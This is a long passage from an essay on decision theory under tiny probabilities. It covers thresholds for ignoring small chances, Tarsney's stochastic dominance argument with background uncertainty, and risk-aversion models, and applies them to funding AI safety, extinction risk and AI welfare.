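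Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling also has reason to care about more than survival. The paper considers several ways of comparing theories with and without a ceiling, and in all of them the best futures are worth at least as much on the theory without one. Suppose both theories assign the same value to the best future, and that humanity will achieve that future if it survives. The world government then gains about 1% of that value on the theory with a low ceiling and loses 4% on the theory without one. The minister should reject the world government unless she is more than 80% confident in the ceiling.

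## Ignoring small probabilities

A ceiling on utility limits how much a prize can count. Small-probability discounting allows prizes of any size, but drops them from the calculation when they are improbable enough. To use it, the minister has to set a threshold and decide which probability to compare with it, but she doesn't need an opinion about whether value has a limit.

### Three centuries of thresholds

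The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early form of the St. Petersburg game, played with a die, in a letter of September 1713 that appears in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). A year later he suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, even when they add enormously to the expected value, but he didn't say how small they had to be.

The naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring small probabilities in an essay published in 1777. As Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) explain in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*, his mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man a one-in-10,000 chance of dying on any given day. Men of that age don't worry about dying today, so Buffon thought people could ignore any less likely event. He also had a child play the St. Petersburg game about 2,000 times. The average payoff was about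 five écus and the largest was 256, although the game's expected value is infinite.

Kosonen reports two later proposals, which rest on similar appeals to what reasonable people ignore.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying today |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a 47-year-old man is to die today than a 37-year-old |
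| Monton (2019) | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A long run of tails, about 50 in a row |

Monton argues that people ought to ignore probabilities below a threshold, which each person may choose within reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2014) argues only that ignoring them is rationally permissible.

Bostrom's Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. This is below all three thresholds, so he could keep his wallet under any of them, though it is only five times smaller than Monton's. The minister's physics project had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of success, about twice Monton's threshold, so Monton's rule would let it go ahead.

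Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the maximum length of the St. Petersburg game in an experiment, and the results support Bernoulli's conjecture that people ignore very small probabilities. But it doesn't follow that they should. Someone who ignores a one-in-10,000 daily risk of death for 30 years has ignored a total risk of about two in three.

### One gamble under each rule

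Discounters also disagree about what to ignore. Suppose the minister can fund either a clinic that is certain to save 15 lives or a research programme that has a 98% chance of saving two. Any one of three unrelated lucky accidents, each with a probability of 0.6%, would make the programme save 1,000 lives instead, and a fourth, with a probability of 0.2%, would make it save a million. To keep the numbers simple, her threshold is 1%.

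- **Outcome discounting** ignores any result whose total probability is below the threshold.
- **State discounting** ignores any improbable state of the world, meaning one particular way for things to turn out.
- **Tail discounting** ranks the results from worst to best and ignores 1% of the probability at each end.

After ignoring something, she scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.

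| Rule | What she ignores | Value of the programme, in lives | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nothing | about 2,020 | Programme |
| Outcome discounting | The million lives | 20 | Programme |
| State discounting | All four accidents | 2 | Clinic |
| Tail discounting | The million lives, part of the chance of 1,000, and a little of the chance of two | about 12 | Clinic |

### Splitting one possibility into many

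State discounting favours the clinic only because the minister counted the three smaller accidents separately. The programme would save 1,000 lives in each, so she could instead treat them as one state with a probability of 1.8%. The programme would then be worth 20 lives again.

Outcome discounting has the same weakness. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether "ten years of happy life" is one outcome or many slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. AI risk can be divided in the same way. If a 10% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the hours of a century, each hour's share is about one in 9 million. A minister who ignores probabilities below one in a million could then ignore the risk in every hour.

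The usual fix is to group equally good outcomes together. This helps with the accidents, but not with gambles that have many different prizes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. If the largest prize is $2 million, each amount has a probability of about one in 2 million. The player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $1 million on average, yet a one-in-a-million threshold would make her ignore every result. A lower threshold would make results count in this game, but not in one where a dart can land on any point of a board and each point pays a different amount, because each result then has a probability of zero.

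Tail discounting handles such games well. It adds up the probabilities of all results at least as good, or at least as bad, as a given one, so splitting results more finely makes no difference. In Pruss's game, it would ignore only the best and worst millionth of the possibilities.

### Choosing an option that is certain to be no better

Critics including Yoaav Isaacs (2016) raise a different problem, which is that ignoring small probabilities can violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose someone is offered a free ticket whose chance of winning $1 million is just below the threshold. Taking the ticket can't leave them worse off and might make them rich, but someone who ignores that chance is indifferent between taking and refusing it.

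An obvious fix is to use the ignored possibilities as tie-breakers. The discounter then takes the ticket. But Kosonen shows that outcome discounting can still go wrong when there is no tie. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 3%. Option A pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing otherwise. Option B is the same except that it pays $100 on number 50. B is never worse than A and could be $90 better. Yet outcome discounting values A at about $5.05 and B at $5, because it ignores the $100 prize in both options and B has one fewer number that pays $10.

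State discounting gives the right answer in this case if the discounter ignores the same numbers for both options. But its rankings can then be circular, as in another of Kosonen's cases, where the threshold is 2%.

| Number picked | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When the discounter compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 lead to the same results, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%. That is high enough for her to count, and A is worth $20. When she compares B with C, number 1 forms its own state with a probability of 1%, so she ignores it and prefers B. When she compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 lead to different results, so she ignores both, and C is worth a dollar more than A. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she compares all three at once, she picks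 B, but she would switch to A if someone withdrew C.

Tail discounting with tie-breaking avoids both problems. In the first case it values A and B equally, at about $5.11, then uses the ignored possibilities to break the tie in B's favour. Another fix is to discard dominated options before discounting. Kosonen notes that this looks ad hoc, and Beckstead and Thomas add that it doesn't help when one option *almost* dominates another.

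Tie-breaking has the same limitation in practice. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that people who exclude improbable states stop caring how improbable or how bad those states are. A company with a one-in-a-million threshold would pay nothing to reduce the risk of a deadly accident from one in 2 million to one in 2 billion. It also wouldn't matter to the company whether the accident would kill ten people or everyone. Tie-breaking would make the company choose the safer of two designs only if they were otherwise equal, but safer designs usually cost more.

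### Paying to lose a way out

Kosonen's main objection to tail discounting is that its followers will pay for something they could have had for free. In a slightly modified version of her example, the threshold is 1% and Ann holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $100. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether she wins $100 or loses $1 million. So she has a 99% chance of winning $100 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Tail discounting ignores the loss and values the ticket at $100.

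If Ann reaches the coin toss, she will be allowed to walk away with nothing. She knows that she would, because the chance of losing $1 million would by then be 50%. At the start, she therefore has a 98% chance of $100 and a 2% chance of nothing, which tail discounting values at about $98.98. So she would pay a dollar then to give up her right to walk away, even though she could keep the ticket without paying by not using that right.

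The size of the loss makes no difference. With a lower threshold, an AI company could reason the same way about an emergency stop. The directors would want to use it in a crisis, but beforehand they would pay to remove it, because the crisis is unlikely and stopping would cost some revenue.

Ann could instead resolve at the start not to walk away, and keep to that plan. She would then have to accept a 50% chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $100. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this, even for someone who normally sticks to her plans.

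Fanatics can suffer guaranteed losses too, as the games with the blue and green coins showed. But those games need unlimited prizes, whereas Ann's ticket has only three possible results, so her predicament is harder to dismiss as a puzzle about infinity.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that the difficulty is general. Some gambles consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so a discounter needs a procedure for telling these gambles apart from promises like the mugger's. According to Cibinel, the procedure will either give verdicts as fanatical as those of expected value theory or produce circular preferences. Tail discounting is among the procedures Cibinel examines, and letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

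A threshold can produce fanatical verdicts. Suppose that a gamble has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives and otherwise saves nobody. With a one-in-a-million threshold, tail discounting gives it no value except to break ties. Raising the chance by 10⁻²⁰ makes the gamble worth about 10³⁰ lives, so a discounter would sacrifice a billion lives for that tiny increase. A vague threshold would make the jump in value less abrupt, but a chance clearly above it would still outweigh any sure good if the prize were large enough. Avoiding fanaticism altogether looks no better, because general anti-fanaticism led to the circle in Tarsney's table.

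Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends discounting small probabilities on the basis of what people can know, while acknowledging that improbable events sometimes matter and that any threshold may look arbitrary. Such an argument supports ignoring a guessed probability, but gives little reason to ignore a one-in-10-million chance in a lottery with published odds. A threshold based on ignorance should therefore depend on the quality of the evidence, much as Karnofsky's limits did.

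### What the threshold applies to

Suppose the minister's threshold is one in a million. She has a credence of 0.01 in a moral view that favours a certain kind of grant, and each such grant has a one in 100 million chance of success.

| What she compares with the threshold | Probability | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Her credence in the moral view | 0.01 | Yes |
| The chance that one grant succeeds | 10⁻⁸ | No |
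| The chance that the view is right and one grant succeeds | 10⁻¹⁰ | No |
| The chance that the view is right and at least one of 100,000 grants succeeds | about 10⁻⁵ | Yes |

Checking each probability separately would be too lenient. A project that depends on five independent conditions, each with a 1% chance of holding, would pass every check, although its chance of success is only 10⁻¹⁰. The joint probability is a better guide because it is the chance that the money does any good. If the minister uses it, she also doesn't have to decide whether her doubts about digital minds are moral or factual, a distinction that could change the result under a robustness requirement.

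But the joint probability depends on how many grants she considers together. About 10,000 grants are enough to reach the threshold, so a ministry that can afford 9,000 should ignore them all and one that can afford 11,000 should count them all, even though each grant is equally likely to succeed in either ministry. The chances also add up only if the grants succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same physical theory, which has a 10⁻⁸ chance of being true, 100,000 grants are no more likely to succeed than one.

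Passing the threshold doesn't make the grants a good use of money. At £1 million each, 100,000 of them would cost £100 billion and have about a one-in-1,000 chance of achieving anything. Even if they succeeded, the result would be valuable only if a view that the minister considers 99% likely to be false were true. But once the grants pass the threshold, the minister judges them by their expected value, so a large enough potential payoff will justify the cost.

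### Counting other people's choices

There are good reasons to consider small risks together. Isaacs objects that someone who ignores a small risk each time it arises may keep taking it until disaster is almost certain. Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices as a group. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seatbelts. The danger on one journey may be negligible even if the danger over a lifetime of driving is not.

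Risks also add up across people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys the noise, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Similarly, if an AI product exposes each of a billion users to a one-in-10-million risk of serious injury, about 100 people will be injured. A company that applied its threshold to each user separately would ignore all of these injuries.

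Adding up the choices of different people is harder to justify. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many defence systems each have only a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores her own system's chance, the asteroid hits. A citizen who writes to the minister is in a similar position. Her letter may have a one-in-10-million chance of changing AI policy, which is below a one-in-a-million threshold, but a million such letters could have a chance of nearly 10%.

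Kosonen suggests that people should sometimes ask whether a group they belong to has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Oddly, this implies that an operator with the only asteroid defence system on Earth should not bother to launch it, but that she should launch it if there are many other systems, even if her own chance of stopping the asteroid is the same in both cases. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. A donor to AI safety could count herself among this year's AI safety donors, or among everyone who has ever tried to prevent human extinction.

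A commenter on the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* asks why someone who cares only about welfare should consider the group at all. She can't choose what the others do, so none of her options has the group's chance of success. One answer is that she should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. Another is evidential decision theory, which treats her choice as evidence about what similar people will choose. The commenter doubts that the evidential answer makes enough difference unless the person choosing also counts similar agents across a vast multiverse. If she does, the group may be large enough to push almost any tiny chance over the threshold, and the acausal stakes that discounting might have excluded would then affect what she should do.

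### Longtermism with a threshold

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that someone who discounts small probabilities should still be a longtermist, even though longtermism seems to rely on tiny chances of affecting an enormous future. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) gives the full argument.

Part of the argument is that the future is large enough even without space settlement or digital minds. Kosonen estimates that a $10,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, and compares this with spending the money on reducing extinction risk. The comparison assumes a constant population of 11 billion and 80-year lifespans. On these assumptions, there will be about 12 trillion more people if humanity lasts another 87,000 years, a figure based on natural extinction risks, and about 140 trillion if it lasts a million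 years.

| Use of $10,000 | Cut in this century's extinction risk | Lives saved if humanity lasts 87,000 years | Lives saved if it lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1,200 | 14,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

AI safety therefore does far better than malaria nets even when the calculation leaves out digital minds. But the calculation doesn't apply a threshold to the donor's own chance of making a difference. Monton's threshold would allow the donations to AI safety and pandemic prevention but exclude the donation to asteroid detection. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would exclude all three.

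Here Kosonen appeals to the group. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce extinction risk by at least one in 100,000, which passes Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's. This deliberately low estimate assumes that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction this century and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the risk is 5%, the reduction is one in 2,000, which also passes Buffon's threshold.

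Large funders don't need to count other people's donations, since a foundation like Coefficient Giving can spend $1 billion on AI safety by itself, and a government can spend far more. Ignoring small probabilities may therefore rule out a small donation to a project but allow a large funder to pay for the whole project. A small donor who supports AI safety for the sake of the far future needs either a convincing reason to count other people's donations or a very low probability threshold.

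### Views and risks above the threshold

The first limit of discounting is that the minister's credences are too high. Her credence in the digital-population view is 0.001, ten times Buffon's threshold. None of the three historical thresholds would exclude that view, so she would still have to reject the slowdown and approve the grant. A threshold above one in 1,000 would exclude it, but she would then also have to ignore a one-in-2,000 chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. No plausible threshold would help against a high-stakes view with a credence of 1% or more.

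A threshold also makes it more important how people arrive at their probabilities. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone gives a doubtful claim, such as the time of perils hypothesis, a substantial probability without offering much new evidence for it. With a one-in-a-million threshold, a claim is ignored if its probability is guessed to be one in 10 million but counts in full if the guess is one in 100,000, and few people could say which guess is better.

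The second limit is that tail discounting still gives almost full weight to small reductions in large risks. Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out, a 5% chance of a future so full of suffering that extinction would have been better, and an 85% chance of a good future with 10¹⁶ lives. A project would shift a probability of 10⁻¹² from extinction to the good future. Under tail discounting with a one-in-a-million threshold, both outcomes still count, because neither is confined to the worst or best millionth of the possibilities. The project is therefore worth about 10,000 lives, almost exactly its expected value.

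Difference-making discounting, which Barrett leans towards, would ignore the project because it has only a 10⁻¹² chance of changing anything. This rule seems closer to what people want from discounting, but it brings back the asteroid problem and the conflict with stochastic dominance. Tail discounting avoids that conflict because it depends on how likely each final outcome is, whoever brings it about.

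For the same reason, tail discounting may not even protect Pascal from the mugger. Kosonen points out that if Pascal already thinks he has a non-negligible chance of going to heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days is no longer an extreme outcome for him. Tail discounting then doesn't let him ignore the mugger's offer, even though the mugger is no more trustworthy than before.

Tail discounting helps when an enormous future is itself improbable. Someone with a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ in a future with 10⁵² lives could ignore it and consider only smaller futures. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to give space settlement or digital minds such a low probability. A minister who agrees will have to count both, and even her smallest influence on them may then outweigh everything else.

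### A threshold for considering AI systems

Buffon used his threshold to identify risks that people could ignore, but some writers on AI welfare use one to identify beings that deserve moral consideration. In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. For the sake of argument, they count a chance of at least one in 1,000 as non-negligible, and they argue that some AI systems will reach that threshold by 2030.

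Sebo and Long's threshold applies to the chance that a being is sentient, not to the chance that an action will help it. A system could meet the threshold even if every proposal for improving its life had a negligible chance of working. The duty also leaves open how much weight the system's interests should get. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Long and Sebo wrote with several colleagues, recommends that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of sentience and agency, and prepare policies for treating those systems appropriately. A company could do all this without letting the possible interests of its systems override those of its users.

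Expected value theory goes much further, because it multiplies the chance of sentience by the number of systems. Suppose a company runs a trillion copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of being sentient. In expectation, a billion of them are sentient. If each would matter as much as a person, their interests could easily outweigh those of the company's customers. But the copies share a design, so most likely either all of them are sentient or none are, and there is a 99.9% chance that none are. By contrast, among a trillion animals of many different kinds, whose chances of sentience were largely independent, some would almost certainly be sentient.

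Sebo's later book, *The Moral Circle* (2025), applies similar reasoning to insects as well as AI systems, and questions whether humans should always take priority when there may be so many other beings who matter. The minister could accept the duty to consider digital minds and still limit their influence, for instance with Chappell's proportional shares.

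## Numerical models of how much the decision rule matters

The rules differ most sharply in examples where a safe bet and a long shot are the only things of value. A real donor or minister acts in a world that already contains an unknown amount of good and bad. Because of this uncertainty, very different rules can lead to the same choice. Modelling the uncertainty also gives a rough estimate of how improbable a long shot has to be before the rules lead to different choices.

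### Why a wide background favours higher expected value

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) imagines that Methuselah is the only sentient being there will ever be. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation, but it seems reasonable for him to refuse it. Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years. The number follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, with a 50% chance of falling between −10,000 and +10,000. A negative total means years of unhappy life.

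The table shows the chance that his total reaches various levels.

| Total, in years | Safe option, no box | Gamble, no box | Safe option, with box | Gamble, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −10,000 | 100% | 100% | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| At least 0 | 100% | 100% | 50.32% | 50.47% |
| At least 100 | 100% | 10% | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,500 | 0% | 10% | 45.57% | 45.73% |
| At least 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 25.16% | 25.26% |

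Neither option stochastically dominates the other until the box is added. The gamble then gives him a better chance of reaching every level, including those not shown in the table. He can no longer defend the safe option as a guarantee of 100 years, because the box may take them away.

The safe option helps him reach a given total only if the box leaves him less than 100 years short of it. The gamble helps if the box leaves him less than 1,500 years short and the gamble pays off, which has a one-in-ten chance. The box's curve is so wide that a gap of up to 1,500 years is roughly 15 times as likely as a gap of up to 100, so the gamble is about 1.5 times as likely to help as the safe option.

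For someone who adds up everyone's welfare, it doesn't matter whether the years belong to one person or to strangers in other galaxies. Her uncertainty about how much value exists in the parts of the world her choice doesn't affect, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty, therefore has the same effect as Methuselah's box. Wilkinson used this effect to challenge people who refuse long shots, while Tarsney uses it to find out how much of expected value reasoning follows from stochastic dominance alone.

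Tarsney proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, a wide enough background with thick enough tails will make the first option stochastically dominant. But Tarsney also proves that for any given background, there is a probability below which no prize, however large, can make a long shot dominate a safe bet.

Even a little background uncertainty has a strong effect on ordinary gambles. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of only 1,000 lives. She can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving people.

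| People the gamble might save | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance, exponential tails | Chance needed for dominance, Cauchy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

In the first row, stochastic dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. In the second, she must take the gamble only if the chance of success is at least 12 times higher.

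### The probability below which anyone may refuse

Suppose the choice is between saving s lives for certain and a probability p of an enormous prize. The long shot is stochastically dominant if, approximately:

> p > s / IQR

IQR is the interquartile range of the background, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Half of the probability lies in that range, so the chance that the world falls short of a middling total by less than s lives is about half of s/IQR. In those cases, the safe bet makes up the shortfall by saving s lives. The long shot makes up the shortfall whenever it succeeds and the world would otherwise have fallen short, which has a probability of about p/2. Comparing these two probabilities gives the condition, which is usually accurate to within a factor of two. If the safe bet saves ten lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the threshold for p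 is about one in 100 million.

Unlike Buffon's or Monton's threshold, this one depends on how good the safe option is. A person who may refuse a long shot when she could save a thousand lives instead might be required to take it when the alternative would save only one.

### What $3,500 can buy

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) applies the condition to a donor with $3,500. In January 2025, GiveWell estimated that its most cost-effective programme, vitamin A supplementation, saved a life for about that amount, so s is 1.

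To estimate the background, Tarsney considers only creatures that have already lived on Earth. The number of humans is uncertain by billions, the number of animals by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Tarsney assumes that an average vertebrate counts for at least one ten-thousandth as much as a human and treats 10¹⁴ human lives as a safe lower bound on the interquartile range. The threshold is then at most 10⁻¹⁴.

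The cautious estimate of how much the money could reduce extinction risk starts from a 1% risk this century, the median from a group of forecasters with good records. Tarsney assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of this risk, and that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the biotechnology risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017. Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate is that $100 billion would lower total extinction risk by one percentage point. Tarsney also allows for a 99% chance that humanity survives but never achieves an astronomically valuable future. The middle column below applies the same steps to Kosonen's deliberately low estimate for AI safety.

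| | Biotechnology, cautious estimate | AI safety, Kosonen's estimate | All extinction risks, Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed effect of spending | $250 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100 |
| Cut in risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance of securing an astronomical future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
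| Compared with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 times too low | 35 times higher | 350 times higher |

Tarsney's two estimates fall on either side of the threshold. Tarsney still thinks that reducing existential risk very probably dominates, because even a 1% credence in an estimate like Todd's gives a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the threshold. The margin is thin, given that the formula can be wrong by a factor of two and the 1% is a guess.

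### Which inputs decide the result

The most important input is the interquartile range, which has nothing to do with extinction. If the donor counts only past humans, Tarsney's lower bound on the range drops to billions of lives, and the threshold could be as high as about 10⁻⁹. Even Todd's estimate would fall below that threshold, and would pass only if the range were at least about 300 billion lives. Tarsney's conclusion is therefore much safer for a donor who gives some weight to the fish, birds and mammals that have ever lived, or who is uncertain about life elsewhere. Uncertainty about life elsewhere could widen the range much more, since *Exceeding Expectations* points out that the size of the universe has no known upper limit.

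The effect of spending matters almost as much. Todd's figure is 2,500 times the cautious one, and both are largely guesswork. The baseline risk makes little difference by comparison. Using the median expert's 6% instead of the forecasters' 1%, both from the same study, would raise the cautious result to 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, still just below the threshold.

The size of the donor's budget doesn't affect the decision as long as each dollar achieves as much as the last. A government with $3.5 billion could save a million lives instead of one, which raises the threshold to 10⁻⁸, but its chance of securing the future is also a million times higher. This is an advantage over small-probability discounting, under which a large ministry had to fund grants that a slightly smaller one had to ignore.

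The size of the payoff hardly matters either, once it is much larger than the spread of the background. An Earth-only future with ten billion people at a time for a billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives, a thousand times the assumed interquartile range. Replacing it with Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives would leave the threshold almost unchanged, so the donor's case for reducing extinction risk doesn't depend on digital minds.

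### Long shots that escape

Any of us might be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If human survival is worth 10⁵² lives, expected value theory might require us to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Suppose these precautions would be as bad for someone as losing a tenth of a life. On Tarsney's figures, stochastic dominance requires them only if they lower the risk of extinction by more than about 10⁻¹⁵, however many future lives are at stake. The real effect is probably far smaller.

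Similarly, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing 10⁵² lives is worth 10²² lives in expectation, but stochastic dominance requires a person to prefer that chance to saving one life only if her background uncertainty has an interquartile range of at least about 10³⁰ lives. Below that range, stochastic dominance permits either choice.

The argument protects less against muggers than one might expect. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of paying and valued his wallet at one happy day. A background of 10¹⁴ lives is about 3 × 10¹⁸ days, so the threshold probability is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. If Pascal cared equally about everyone's happiness, handing over the wallet would stochastically dominate keeping it. He could refuse only if he thought the mugger was several hundred times less likely to pay.

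Tarsney anticipates the objection that the argument requires too many gambles, and replies that stochastic dominance is far more secure than anyone's intuitions about long shots, so such a result would be a discovery, not a reason to reject the principle. That seems right for people who accept the argument's other assumptions, but Pascal's case is also a reason to examine those assumptions more closely.

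### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that value is additive, meaning that total value is the value of what the choice affects plus the value of everything else, and impartial, meaning that welfare counts equally wherever it occurs. It also applies to people who care about promises and rights as well as total welfare, unless they give those concerns as much weight as millions or billions of lives. It doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the difference she makes. Barrett's difference-making discounting is exempt because it violates stochastic dominance. Tail discounting with tie-breaking and an ordinary ceiling on utility both satisfy stochastic dominance, so they must agree with expected value above Tarsney's threshold.

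The background must also have thick tails, meaning that there is a limit to how much more probable one total can be than a neighbouring total, even among extreme totals. A normal distribution has no such limit. With a normal background, the safe bet would give a very slightly better chance of avoiding some extremely bad totals, so the long shot would not dominate.

Tarsney defends thick tails partly by arguing that nobody has the evidence to confidently distinguish between, say, a universe with −18 trillion units of value and one with a single unit less. Moreover, anyone who gives some credence to a thick-tailed distribution ends up with thick tails overall, because that distribution dominates at the extremes. This is a strong argument, but it lets a small credence in a particular description of the universe have a large effect on the conclusion. Tarsney acknowledges that it also leaves open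 what to do if the universe is infinite.

Finally, the background has to be independent of both the choice and its results. This assumption is reasonable when the background is past animals and the choice concerns a malaria programme, but much less so for some of the stranger considerations in AI strategy.

### Different kinds of risk aversion

Tarsney uses models to study when the decision rule stops mattering. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities examined how priorities change when funders reject expected value. Its *Causes and uncertainty* introduces reports that assess two common claims: that people should maximise expected value, and that doing so means putting existential risk above everything else. The causes considered include protecting children from malaria, reducing suffering on factory farms and mitigating threats from AI.

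One report in Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* applies several kinds of risk aversion to work on animals. Another considers contractualism, a view that focuses on the moral claims of individuals, and measures success by the claims met per dollar, adjusted for their strength. Clatterbuck (2024) summarises the results for existential risk in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*. Different models of risk aversion often favour different projects, though they agree on some actions.

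Simple arithmetic shows why "risk aversion" doesn't point in one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a terrible future in which AI systems suffer on a vast scale, a 10% chance of extinction and an 89% chance of a good future with ten billion more lives. A funder has three options:

- **Malaria nets** save 1,000 lives whatever happens.
- **AI safety** research shifts one in a million of probability from extinction to the good future.
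- **Digital welfare** standards prevent suffering equivalent to 500,000 lives, but only in the terrible future.

A funder who is averse to bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. One who is averse to making no difference worries that the money will achieve nothing. The table represents both attitudes by squaring probabilities, as in Buchak's theory. For the first, it squares the chance that the world does at least as well as a given level, and for the second, the chance that the project makes a difference. A funder who is averse to ambiguity distrusts poorly supported probabilities, so in this example she uses the lowest figures she finds plausible, a one-in-100-million effect for AI safety and a 0.01% chance of the terrible future.

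| Attitude | Malaria nets | AI safety | Digital welfare | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | AI safety, digital welfare, nets |
| Averse to bad outcomes | 1,000 | 17,800 | 9,950 | AI safety, digital welfare, nets |
| Averse to making no difference | 1,000 | 0.01 | 50 | Nets, digital welfare, AI safety |
| Averse to ambiguity | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | Nets, AI safety, digital welfare |

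Aversion to bad outcomes makes both long shots look better, because they protect against the worst futures. Under the other two attitudes, bed nets rank first. A policymaker who says the government should be cautious about AI could mean any of these three attitudes.

Background uncertainty removes part of this disagreement. If the range of outcomes in the example is small compared with the background uncertainty, AI safety stochastically dominates nets at the probabilities in the first row. The funder who is averse to bad outcomes will then rank the two much as an expected-value maximiser does. The funder who is averse to making no difference can keep preferring nets only by rejecting stochastic dominance. The ambiguity-averse funder can prefer nets without rejecting it, because she disagrees about the probabilities.

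### How long the benefits last

None of these attitudes caps the value of the good future. If that future contained 10¹⁶ lives instead of ten billion, AI safety would be worth 10,000 lives even to the funder who is averse to making no difference, and it would rank first under every attitude in the table. The length and size of the future can therefore matter more than the form of risk aversion. Clatterbuck likewise reports that the expected value of existential risk projects depends most on how long their effects persist and how civilisation grows. Rethink Priorities built a separate model to test how sensitive the value of existential risk mitigation is to such assumptions, including the time of perils hypothesis.

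The result of the $3,500 comparison depends heavily on persistence. On the cautious estimate, the money cuts extinction risk by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so it does more good than saving one life only if survival is worth more than about seven trillion lives. With ten billion people at a time and 100-year lives, that is about 70,000 years of survival. If extinction risk stays at 1% per century, survival is worth only about a trillion lives, so the money saves 0.14 of a life in expectation and the vitamin programme is better. A wide background can't reverse this, because an option with lower expected value never becomes stochastically dominant.

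The models' results also depend on the future being good on balance. Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* examines what follows if we are largely or completely ignorant of whether it will be. In a strong form, this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. No attitude to risk can settle whether the future will be good.

In response, Rethink Priorities committed in a statement on risk and uncertainty to using several decision theories in its models instead of relying on expected value alone. This is a kind of robustness requirement for decision rules. It can reveal when a recommendation depends on one attitude to risk, but every rule in the model may still rely on the same estimate of how long humanity will last.

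### Ordinary AI policy and stranger considerations

For AI policies that substantially affect risk, the choice of decision rule matters little. Suppose a safety law would impose losses equivalent to 10,000 lives and lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. After Tarsney's hundredfold discount for futures that fall short, the law has a one in 10,000 chance of securing an astronomical future. That is above the threshold, which is one in 100,000 with a background of only a billion lives and one in ten billion with Tarsney's 10¹⁴. The law would also save about 80 million living people in expectation, so the minister's present-people view would support it too. She most needs to know whether the law would really lower the risk.

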